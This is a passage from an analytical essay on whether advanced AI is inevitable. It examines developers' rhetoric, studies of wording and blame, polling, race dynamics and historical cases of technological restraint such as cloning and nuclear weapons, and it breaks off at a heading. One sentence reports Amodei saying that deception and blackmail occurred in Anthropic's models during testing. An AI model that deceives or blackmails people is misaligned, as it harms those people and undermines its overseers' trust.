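Anthropic had published something close to the rewritten version five days earlier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its AI model to have, says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves". It calls this a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it's better for developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier. The clause about AI "coming regardless" doesn't say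 who would build it.

The justification depends on that clause, which could mean at least two things. One is the arrival claim, that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, which does little to justify building it now. The clause could also mean that other companies will build it just as soon whether or not Anthropic does. This is the timing half of the no-difference claim, and it would support the bet much better but is much easier to doubt. Naming the builders would have required choosing between these meanings.

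A speaker can name who is acting and still leave out some of the options. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI could either release AI gradually, so that people had time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and then release it all at once. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* calls this a false dichotomy. Altman was clear about who was acting, but he left out the option of not building the system.

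### What researchers have found in developers' texts

Several researchers have studied this kind of language more systematically, often using the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a group's shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology make possible. Institutions support the vision, and people act it out in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare how different countries thought about nuclear power.

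Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied it to two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The first is about a thousand words long and the second about ten thousand. Barkett read them closely, looking at how their wording supports the authority of the companies behind them, and found four rhetorical operations in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The author keeps his distance from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
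- **Teleological naturalisation.** AI becomes the next stage of history. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The author admits there are risks, but the optimistic forecast stays as it was.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The company seems essential to the good future even though the author hardly mentions it. Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

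Barkett argues that because two rivals with such different styles make the same moves, the moves probably come from their companies' position. Two essays can't establish this. Barkett accepts that the executives may have imitated each other. A professor with nothing to sell might also make all four moves in a long, hopeful essay about a new technology, and Barkett had no such essay to compare. Barkett also calls Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" a passive construction, but it is active, with a technology as its subject. Barkett is still right that Altman turns years of research, investment and argument into a bare fact.

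Both essays are about AI's benefits, so the findings may not all apply to warnings, but at least one does. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", then ends by imagining thousands of worlds facing the same test, with humanity's survival depending on "our spirit and our soul". Barkett would count a hedge as genuine if it narrowed the author's later claims. Amodei's uncertainty about the risks partly meets that standard, since it's his reason for asking governments for only limited rules, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to build more slowly.

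*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) used a larger sample of 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven AI executives and investors. The study started from a list of 19 powerful people and kept those who had written most about technology and society. It excluded Musk and Hassabis because they had published nothing long enough. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences with codes such as "utopian future" or "minimisation" of a concern, and scored each text by counting the codes that expressed excessive trust in technology and subtracting a weighted count of the sceptical codes.

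Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the author admitted a risk but then argued in technology's favour, for example by proposing a technical fix. Only the investor Marc Andreessen, in a manifesto, admitted no risks.

Both numbers are somewhat less damning than they sound. The code for progress covers sentences that call technology "essential, primary, or inevitable", so an author could get it without suggesting that AI is unstoppable. An argument that some worry is mistaken counts as favouring technology, even if the argument is good. Pérez-Urbina also found big differences within the group. The most sceptical text was Amodei's 2023 remarks about Anthropic's safety policy.

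The two studies disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett reads the essay as presenting AI as historically inevitable. Pérez-Urbina uses it as an example of "benign techno-optimism", a category defined partly by challenges to the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. The essay could support both readings, since Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But neither reading is strong evidence by itself, because two careful readers using related methods reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same text.

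Researchers have called writing by non-developers deterministic too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos: Andreessen's, one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They examined each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and how much it leaves for people to decide, and found determinism in all three. MIRI thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, Andreessen expects abundance if markets are left alone, and DAIR, which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised people, expects AI to entrench inequality.

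However, each of these predictions is conditional. MIRI expects disaster unless governments create a way to switch AI development off, and DAIR expects injustice unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev recognise these conditions but still call the predictions determinist, which stretches the term a long way, because a determinist would expect the same outcome whatever people did. Their comparison is more convincing as evidence that people on every side describe AI as a force with a direction of its own. MIRI has no product to protect, but it also makes the technology the subject of the sentence when it writes that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

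### Where developers do name themselves

Selected quotations can make developers look evasive or, almost as easily, frank. In January, Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up "our progress in building the next generation of AI systems". He disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and said the company uses them because "we feel that using them is the right thing to do". Altman specified whom he meant by "we" when he wrote that "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world".

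Amodei tends to name the people acting when he discusses how to build or use AI. He is more likely to leave them out when he discusses whether AI will come at all. He writes that "AI companies have a choice" about whether to steer their customers towards cutting staff or doing more with the same staff, and three sentences later that the market "will inevitably produce both". This fits his view in 2025 that people could steer AI's development but couldn't stop it. Someone who sincerely believed that would write this way, so we can't conclude from the wording that he was trying to dodge responsibility, or that he was wrong.

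Agentless sentences are also ordinary. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* reports about 800 passives in its collection of education research, of which 780 named no agent. The count came from rough automatic rules, but even a large error would leave agentless passives in the great majority. The academics who wrote those papers had no AI company to defend. People leave out the agent when it's obvious, unknown or too long to list, and most readers of Amodei's essay know that he runs an AI company.

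Counting words across many documents avoids the problem of hand-picked quotations, but it doesn't show whether the documents say who is creating the risks. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 454 documents that OpenAI had written or co-written between 2015 and 2025. On the company's website in 2024, words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, and "ethics" and related words seven times. The count for safety words would be the same whether or not the sentences containing them said who was creating the danger.

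None of these studies ran experiments on readers, which would be needed to find out what effect the wording has. Developers' motives are even harder to establish. A useful test would be to check whether developers name themselves more often when describing achievements than when describing harm, because innocent habits of English should affect both about equally. *The Gentle Singularity* has at least one such contrast. Altman writes that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways", but when describing the costs, he expects "whole classes of jobs going away". Amodei's essay fits the pattern less well, since he says that deception and blackmail have occurred in "our AI models" during testing.

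## What does being told that AI is inevitable do to its audience?

Calling AI inevitable could change whom people blame for its dangers, whether they resist it, and whether other companies rush to build it. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on blame and resistance, but most are about fires, elections and traffic laws. The case for an effect on other companies rests mainly on an argument, along with a few founders' accounts of why they started their companies.

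### Blame

In *How much for a transitive?* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 Stanford students a short story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version she "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read that Mrs Smith toppled the candle rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 among the others, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689.

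Fausey and Boroditsky then told 179 other students how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs Smith. The wording still changed the amount the students made her pay by $153. But the amount differed by about $550 between the panel's harshest and mildest verdicts, so explicit information about fault had a much larger effect than the wording.

The effect appears even when people already know what happened. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl show, in which a dance move by Justin Timberlake left Janet Jackson's breast bare on live television. Nearly all of them had heard of it, and some watched the video during the experiment. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. Watching the video didn't remove the gap. So agentless wording could still affect readers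 who know that Amodei runs an AI company.

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two fire experiments with a large sample of English speakers in the United States and got the same results. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the effect on blame was smaller and the wording didn't change the fine, so the finding looks less reliable outside English.

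Descriptions of a restaurant fire are still very different from AI companies' statements about AI. Fausey and Boroditsky compared "she toppled it" with "it toppled" and didn't test the passive voice, so their results bear more directly on Altman's "the takeoff has started" than on Amodei's passive "about to be handed". They also studied accidents, whereas companies build AI on purpose and over many years. Beliefs about blame also affect wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* found that people who thought an outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with wording like "she broke it". A developer who sincerely thinks AI would arrive anyway may leave people out of the sentence for a similar reason.

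Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested the effects of language about AI itself. They started from a portrait that Christie's advertised as "not the product of a human mind" and sold in 2018 for $432,500. In their main experiment, about 320 people read a story about the making of an AI artwork. Some read that a human artist used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was an artist that acted by itself.

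People who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Going by the test statistics, each shift was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Humanlike language therefore moved responsibility from one person to another instead of reducing it for both. It's hard to say which of the two an AI company resembles, because in the study the technologist wrote the algorithm and the artist trained it, while a frontier developer does both.

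The FrameWorks Institute tried the reverse, telling people about the humans who choose AI's data, program it and test it. Its guide for advocates, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), reports that readers became less likely to think AI works without humans. The evidence comes from surveys of 7,867 US adults. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, when chatbots were new to most people.

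FrameWorks also found that telling people AI isn't conscious made them see it as something humans can control, and calmed their fear that it might take over. FrameWorks counts this as a benefit, but anyone who thinks a takeover is a real danger would be less likely to see the reduced fear as good.

### Acceptance and resistance

People sometimes come to like an outcome more when they think it's likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost showed 288 people a made-up expert forecast (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Depending on the version, it predicted that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win by eight points or by four, or that the two would tie. Republicans and Democrats tended to rate a candidate as more desirable when his victory looked more likely, even if they opposed him, though the increase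 in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

Kay and colleagues then told 203 students that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of going up or down. Students minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it was less likely. The odds didn't affect how they felt about small changes. If attitudes to AI work the same way, people who expect AI to greatly change their lives would think somewhat better of it after hearing that nobody can stop it, while people who don't expect it to affect them wouldn't change their minds.

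Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can instead turn against a restriction when it might still not take effect. They told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect, and others read that it would probably pass but still needed a majority vote by officials. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, frequent drivers liked the lower limits more when the law was certain and less when it was only likely.

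A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People cared less about being able to do this if the ban was certain, and more if it had even a small chance of failing. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

These results are in some tension, since Kay and colleagues found that acceptance of an election result was still rising when its likelihood reached 80%, while Laurin and colleagues found a backlash against a phone ban that was very likely to pass. The results differ possibly because a phone ban takes away something people already do, which an election result doesn't. AI could resemble either, since people might lose their jobs to it but it doesn't forbid them anything.

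If Laurin and colleagues are right, it matters a lot whether the audience believes AI is certain or only very likely. An executive who calls AI unstoppable and then mentions ways to slow it down might provoke more resistance than one who said nothing. This is a guess, because both papers are general psychology and neither tested claims about AI.

People may also accept a change mostly after it happens. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports field studies in which people rationalised a change more once it had taken effect, as San Franciscans did with a ban on plastic water bottles. If the same is true of superintelligence, people would mostly come to accept it when it was too late to prevent it.

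An experiment that did concern AI found very little effect. As UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes, Menon and Zhang told Americans in March 2024 that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the early date weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read the late one. Every version predicted that the technology would arrive, so the experiment only tested the effect of changing the date. Still, if people's beliefs about AI are as hard to change as Menon thinks, a line in an executive's essay probably won't change them much either.

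Polls show many Americans feel they have little power over AI and want it to go slower. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% said products using AI made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future. RealClearPolling took this to mean that people see AI's expansion as all but inevitable. But people who expect to use AI tools more may still think governments could stop superintelligence.

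Feeling powerless hadn't made most Americans content with the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a few weeks after Amodei called slowing down "fundamentally untenable". It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

### How a forecast of a race can start one

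A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast of a bank run can cause one, because savers who hear it take their money out. Critics think that forecasts about AI are more like the bank run. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". The process he describes goes roughly like this:

1. Executives say that human-level AI is close and that somebody will build it regardless.
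2. Investors who believe them put money into the likely winners, since staying out wouldn't stop the technology and would cost them the profits.
3. Researchers go where the money is, and other kinds of AI research lose people and funding.
4. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies.
5. Each company sees its rivals growing and speeds up, and the resulting progress looks like proof that the forecast was right.

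The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that warnings of catastrophe can contribute to the same process, because if AI is powerful enough to be that dangerous, the United States won't want China to have it first.

A forecast that AI is inevitable can start a race only among companies that would otherwise have held back. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or go slowly. Each gets 3 points if both go slowly, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it goes slowly while the other races. Let *p* be one company's estimate of the chance that its rival will go slowly. On average, going slowly is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so going slowly is better whenever *p* is above one half. If both companies put *p* at 60%, both hold back. If a confident speech about the unstoppable race lowers *p* to 40% for both, they both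 race and the forecast comes true.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 4 points rather than 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*, so both companies race whatever anyone predicts. But developers usually say, as Anthropic did in June 2026, that they would hold back if others did. If that's true, public statements that nobody will ever slow down do harm by making companies less willing to hold back. Amodei's worry that predictions of doom are self-fulfilling applies equally to his January claim about pace.

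The best evidence that this has already happened comes from the founders of AI companies. Altman, who wanted to build advanced AI before Google did, and Musk both said they were joining in because AI was coming anyway. By their own accounts, then, two of the four biggest frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, exist partly for that reason. The founders may have had other motives, and they were right that Google was working on AI, but each added another competitor to the race.

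Belief and money aren't enough to make a technology work, however. The AI Now Institute points out that in the 1980s the Reagan administration, anxious about Japan, spent a billion dollars on a failed programme of general advances in AI. O'Sullivan himself notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. Today's investors are also responding to enormous improvements in the models, and would probably have spent a great deal even if no executive had called AI inevitable.

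### Has the claim closed the debate?

O'Sullivan argues that once people accept that human-level AI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". The AI Now Institute says the idea of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. Müller and Spielkamp write that talk of inevitability shifts discussion from what kinds of AI people want, and who should build them, to how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming".

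Being told that AI is inevitable does not reliably end debate about it. Developers had been calling AI unstoppable for years, yet in the summer and autumn of 2026 both their employees and some of their chief executives called for ways to slow it down. There was local opposition too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

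It's less clear that the general public changed its mind. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast. But Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's collection of polls, includes one from August 2023 in which 72% of voters already preferred to slow it down, and one from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow down. The questions and samples differ, so these figures don't show whether concern rose or fell.

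Trust in businesses' use of AI hasn't declined steadily either. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 and 2024. Most Americans seem to have wanted slower AI development all along, and years of hearing that AI was unstoppable don't seem to have changed their minds. The main change in 2026 was that people inside the companies began to agree with them.

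The argument about racing China has not persuaded most voters either. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

The critics may be right that the claim has a narrower effect, which is to make people doubt that anyone can act on what they want. The Next Web (2026) reported that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that this kind of doubt has grown since 2023. Developers' claims could explain this, but so could people distrusting their government about most things or having watched AI improve faster than lawmakers could respond. Nobody knows what these people would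 have thought if developers had never called AI unstoppable.

Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about the changed question is better supported. Developers' proposals in 2026 were mostly about pace and safeguards, and few developers discussed whether to build superintelligence at all.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the industry's language about extinction in September 2023 and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory but doesn't prove it, since companies were also lobbying against the Act in more ordinary ways. Warnings of catastrophe have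 also led people to demand much stricter limits than the Act contains, as Yudkowsky did in 2023.

### Helping people prepare

Developers can reasonably reply that people need to know what's coming. If AI is going to replace a lot of office work within a few years, workers should hear about it before they choose a degree or take on a mortgage, and governments before they set their budgets. A critic who wrongly persuades people that AI can easily be stopped leaves them unprepared. Many people seem to want preparation. According to Public Citizen's memo, almost three quarters of Americans say the government needs to act to prevent job losses from AI.

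Menon and Zhang's experiment is a reason to doubt that the warning alone works. They concluded that making the threat feel closer may not win public support for regulation or a safety net, two of the main ways a country could prepare. A warning may still help officials and employers whose job is to plan ahead.

The reply also supports only part of what developers have said. To prepare for AI, people need to know that it will probably arrive and roughly when. They don't need to believe that nobody could delay it, and if that belief is false, they could lose years of preparation time by holding it. An executive can warn accountants that AI may do most of their work by 2030 without adding that no government could delay this until 2035.

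## Does the history of technology show that inventions cannot be held back?

People who doubt that any government could delay AI by several years often cite the history of technology, in which inventors who have never met keep inventing the same things. Inventions may therefore come when the groundwork is ready, whatever any one person decides.

### The case that inventions are inevitable

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray came up with nearly the same telephone. On 14 February 1876, Bell's lawyer applied for a US patent and Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice with the patent office. If Bell had given up a week earlier, presumably people would have had telephones about as soon, and Gray would have been credited with inventing them.

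In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. For example, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and four scientists formulated the law of conservation of energy in 1847 (both quoted by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on the blog The Technium). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

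The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people would make independently, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. His case comes close to testing whether the same discoveries would have been made without him.

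Bostrom (2009) proposed a much broader principle in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom argues that progress in other fields makes a neglected technology easier to develop. If every government banned research on advanced AI for a century while people kept improving computers, mathematics and brain science, a small team might be able to build advanced AI in a few months by the end of that century. The ban would fail if even one team evaded it, so it would have to become stricter over time to keep working.

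The conjecture applies unless technological development ends. Banning AI wouldn't end technological development, because research on everything else would continue, but something like the collapse of civilisation would. The conjecture also claims less than people sometimes think. Bostrom gives no dates, and accepts that funding decisions can make a capability arrive sooner or later. He allows that some possible technologies may be too hard ever to develop, and that people might never develop something they could have. He also points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

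The most forceful recent version of the argument comes from a company with a stake in the answer. Mechanize is a startup that wants to automate work, and its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They argue as follows:

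1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in roughly a fixed order. British and German engineers, working separately, first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and the concept of zero, although their ancestors and those of the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years.
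2. Societies can restrain a technology if they have a good substitute. Americans could nearly give up nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread.
3. Attempts to suppress a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages therefore fail. Catholic monarchs couldn't control the printing press, Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.
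4. AI offers such advantages, because a machine can in principle do any task. A country that refused to adopt it would fall far behind.
5. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the full automation of work is inevitable. They also think it's desirable, and that people should hurry it along.

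The point about substitutes seems to be the strongest part of the argument. It goes beyond a list of inventions that happened to coincide, because it implies that people will give up only what they can do without, and one can check that prediction against the record.

### What simultaneous invention leaves open

Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone. The patent system offered the winner a monopoly, and no government had forbidden the work. Their near tie is good evidence that the telephone was within reach of at least two people who wanted it, but not that they would have carried on if telephones had been illegal and their investors had risked prison.

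In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support, but they mostly discuss the knowledge and tools. Laws, funding and public opinion can change which problems investigators work on.

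Language models illustrate why attention matters, since AI seems to have been easier to delay before anyone had seen what large models could do. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that the computing power for GPT-2 had existed for more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. People hadn't known whether it was worth doing. Once they knew, the wait became much shorter. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a much stronger model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

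Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. But nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, according to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The 11-year delay happened even though demand was enormous and no one was trying to hold penicillin back.

The comparison with the Aztecs is also evidence against the idea that technology develops at a set pace. Cortés arrived with steel, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had. People in Europe and Asia had by then been working iron for more than two thousand years. Two civilisations can therefore develop many of the same things and still be thousands of years apart on others. This still fits fairly well with the claim that inventions eventually arrive.

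Kelly, who has argued at length for technological inevitability, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that it is difficult to prove. Convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time.

A list of inventions also leaves out everything that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent and pay little attention to those that were never built. For example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, that was never built.

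Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, abandoned it or never built it, and says that many of them need much more investigation. Some look weak. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who wanted to go touring and thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further without a long stop to recharge. Another case is from the early 1990s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme that had failed to build thinking machines. People who give up on a failed technology might still rush to build one that works.

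Maas accepts that it's often hard to tell why people abandoned a technology, but he objects to assuming that any abandoned technology must have been useless. Anyone who assumes this will never recognize a case of restraint, however many there are.

### Where people did hold back

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The US government issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as scientists became less worried.

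This delay was short, and nobody at Asilomar wanted to abandon the technology. The biologists mainly wanted time to write safety rules. They got it because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and companies weren't yet selling products made this way.

Restraint has lasted much longer with human cloning. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and governments around the world took similar steps. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* reviews the predictions that *WIRED* magazine published between 1997 and 2002. In 1998, Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human before anyone could ban it, wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A February 2001 cover predicted that someone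 would do it within 12 months. The president of a biotech company told the magazine that it was already happening because it was "too easy."

There is still no credible report of a cloned person. Karpf argues that this is because science doesn't depend on lone geniuses who break the rules. A team would have needed laboratories, a lot of money and a willingness to deceive its university's ethics board, and Dolly had taken 277 attempts. On this account, difficulty as well as restraint held cloning back, so cloning is weaker evidence that bans work than it first appears.

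Barnett and colleagues have another explanation. They think cloning would take many decades to give a country a real advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They're right that we can learn little from cloning about technologies that give an advantage immediately. But anyone can defend a prediction that has no date by saying it hasn't come true yet. Some people who called cloning inevitable did give a date, and they were wrong.

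Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Scientists had generally held back from it, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

His experiment didn't start a race. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly agreed to hold back. National laws and the threat of professional disgrace probably explain much of this restraint. A rogue scientist would also struggle to keep the work secret, because it requires willing parents and eventually produces a baby. The restraint may be temporary, since many scientists who object to editing embryos now would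 accept it once it's safe.

**Nuclear weapons.** In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Governments undertook or considered an estimated 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, according to Maas's Verfassungsblog article, and abandoned most of them.

Lovely credits deliberate diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It also helped that making bomb fuel takes large plants, which inspectors can look for. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them a substitute for bombs of their own.

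Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, and they are partly right, because the strongest military powers built them and kept them. But most of the countries that considered building a bomb gave up the idea, and the number of warheads in the world has fallen to less than 20% of its 1986 peak, largely because of international agreements.

It's less clear that the first atomic bomb had to arrive when it did. Lovely notes that the United States built it partly because it mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it isn't clear when "or possibly even if" anyone would have built one without the wartime project. The doubt about timing is easier to accept than the doubt about whether a bomb would ever have been built, because Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all worked on the problem during the war.

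President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned these weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

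The United States abandoned biological weapons, while the Soviet Union only pretended to. Giving them up was easier for the Americans because germs are unreliable on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The United States kept to its decision despite the Soviet violation, partly because the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from cheating.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

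Few people would pay for a clone, whereas employers in almost every industry can use AI. Maas himself warns against too much optimism. He writes that it was easier for one country or institution to hold back when a technology was far from working and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and no single institution controls AI. AI comes closest to meeting the last condition, public dislike, since most Americans tell pollsters they want it developed more slowly.

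AI is also hard to ban because it's general. A government can outlaw cloning babies and still allow cloning sheep, but it's much harder to write a law that stops superintelligence and still allows medical AI, because one model might be useful for both. Lovely suggests restricting only the most expensive training runs, which would leave developers free to build specialised systems. That could work as long as dangerous models stay expensive to train.

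On the whole, the cases fit the claim that people give up what they can replace. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, fits it too, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. If that claim is right, superintelligence will be very hard to give up, because a country without it would have no obvious way to compensate if a rival built it. The Soviet violation would also have mattered far more if the secret programme had been building superintelligence instead of producing anthrax.

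But people can sometimes create a substitute for a technology. In a reply to Barnett and colleagues, the Cosmos Institute calls for the AI equivalent of renewable energy, by which it means powerful AI that keeps people in charge. Barnett and colleagues would answer that AI that needs people will lose to AI that doesn't. They may be right about work such as cleaning rooms, but in other work customers, voters or courts may insist on a human, and laws can make full automation less profitable.

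The argument from advantage also assumes that advanced AI benefits whoever builds it, which Grace questions. If superintelligence would probably destroy the world, its makers would lose everything too, so they would have no fundamental economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagreed about the danger. In that case, holding AI back would largely mean persuading a fairly small number of powerful people that AI could kill them. This is difficult, but economic incentives don't make it impossible.

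*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Nuclear inspections suggest that it could, because no international body did anything like them before the 1950s. Counting on a similar improvement in time for AI would be optimistic, but one can't conclude that the future is fixed just by assuming that cooperation won't improve.

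Among the failures Barnett and colleagues list, encryption looks most like AI. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for investigators, but people could copy the software over the internet. They can copy a finished AI model in the same way if its developer publishes it. But training a leading model takes a large data centre, so it is closer to enriching uranium than to copying a file.

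### Arrival and pace

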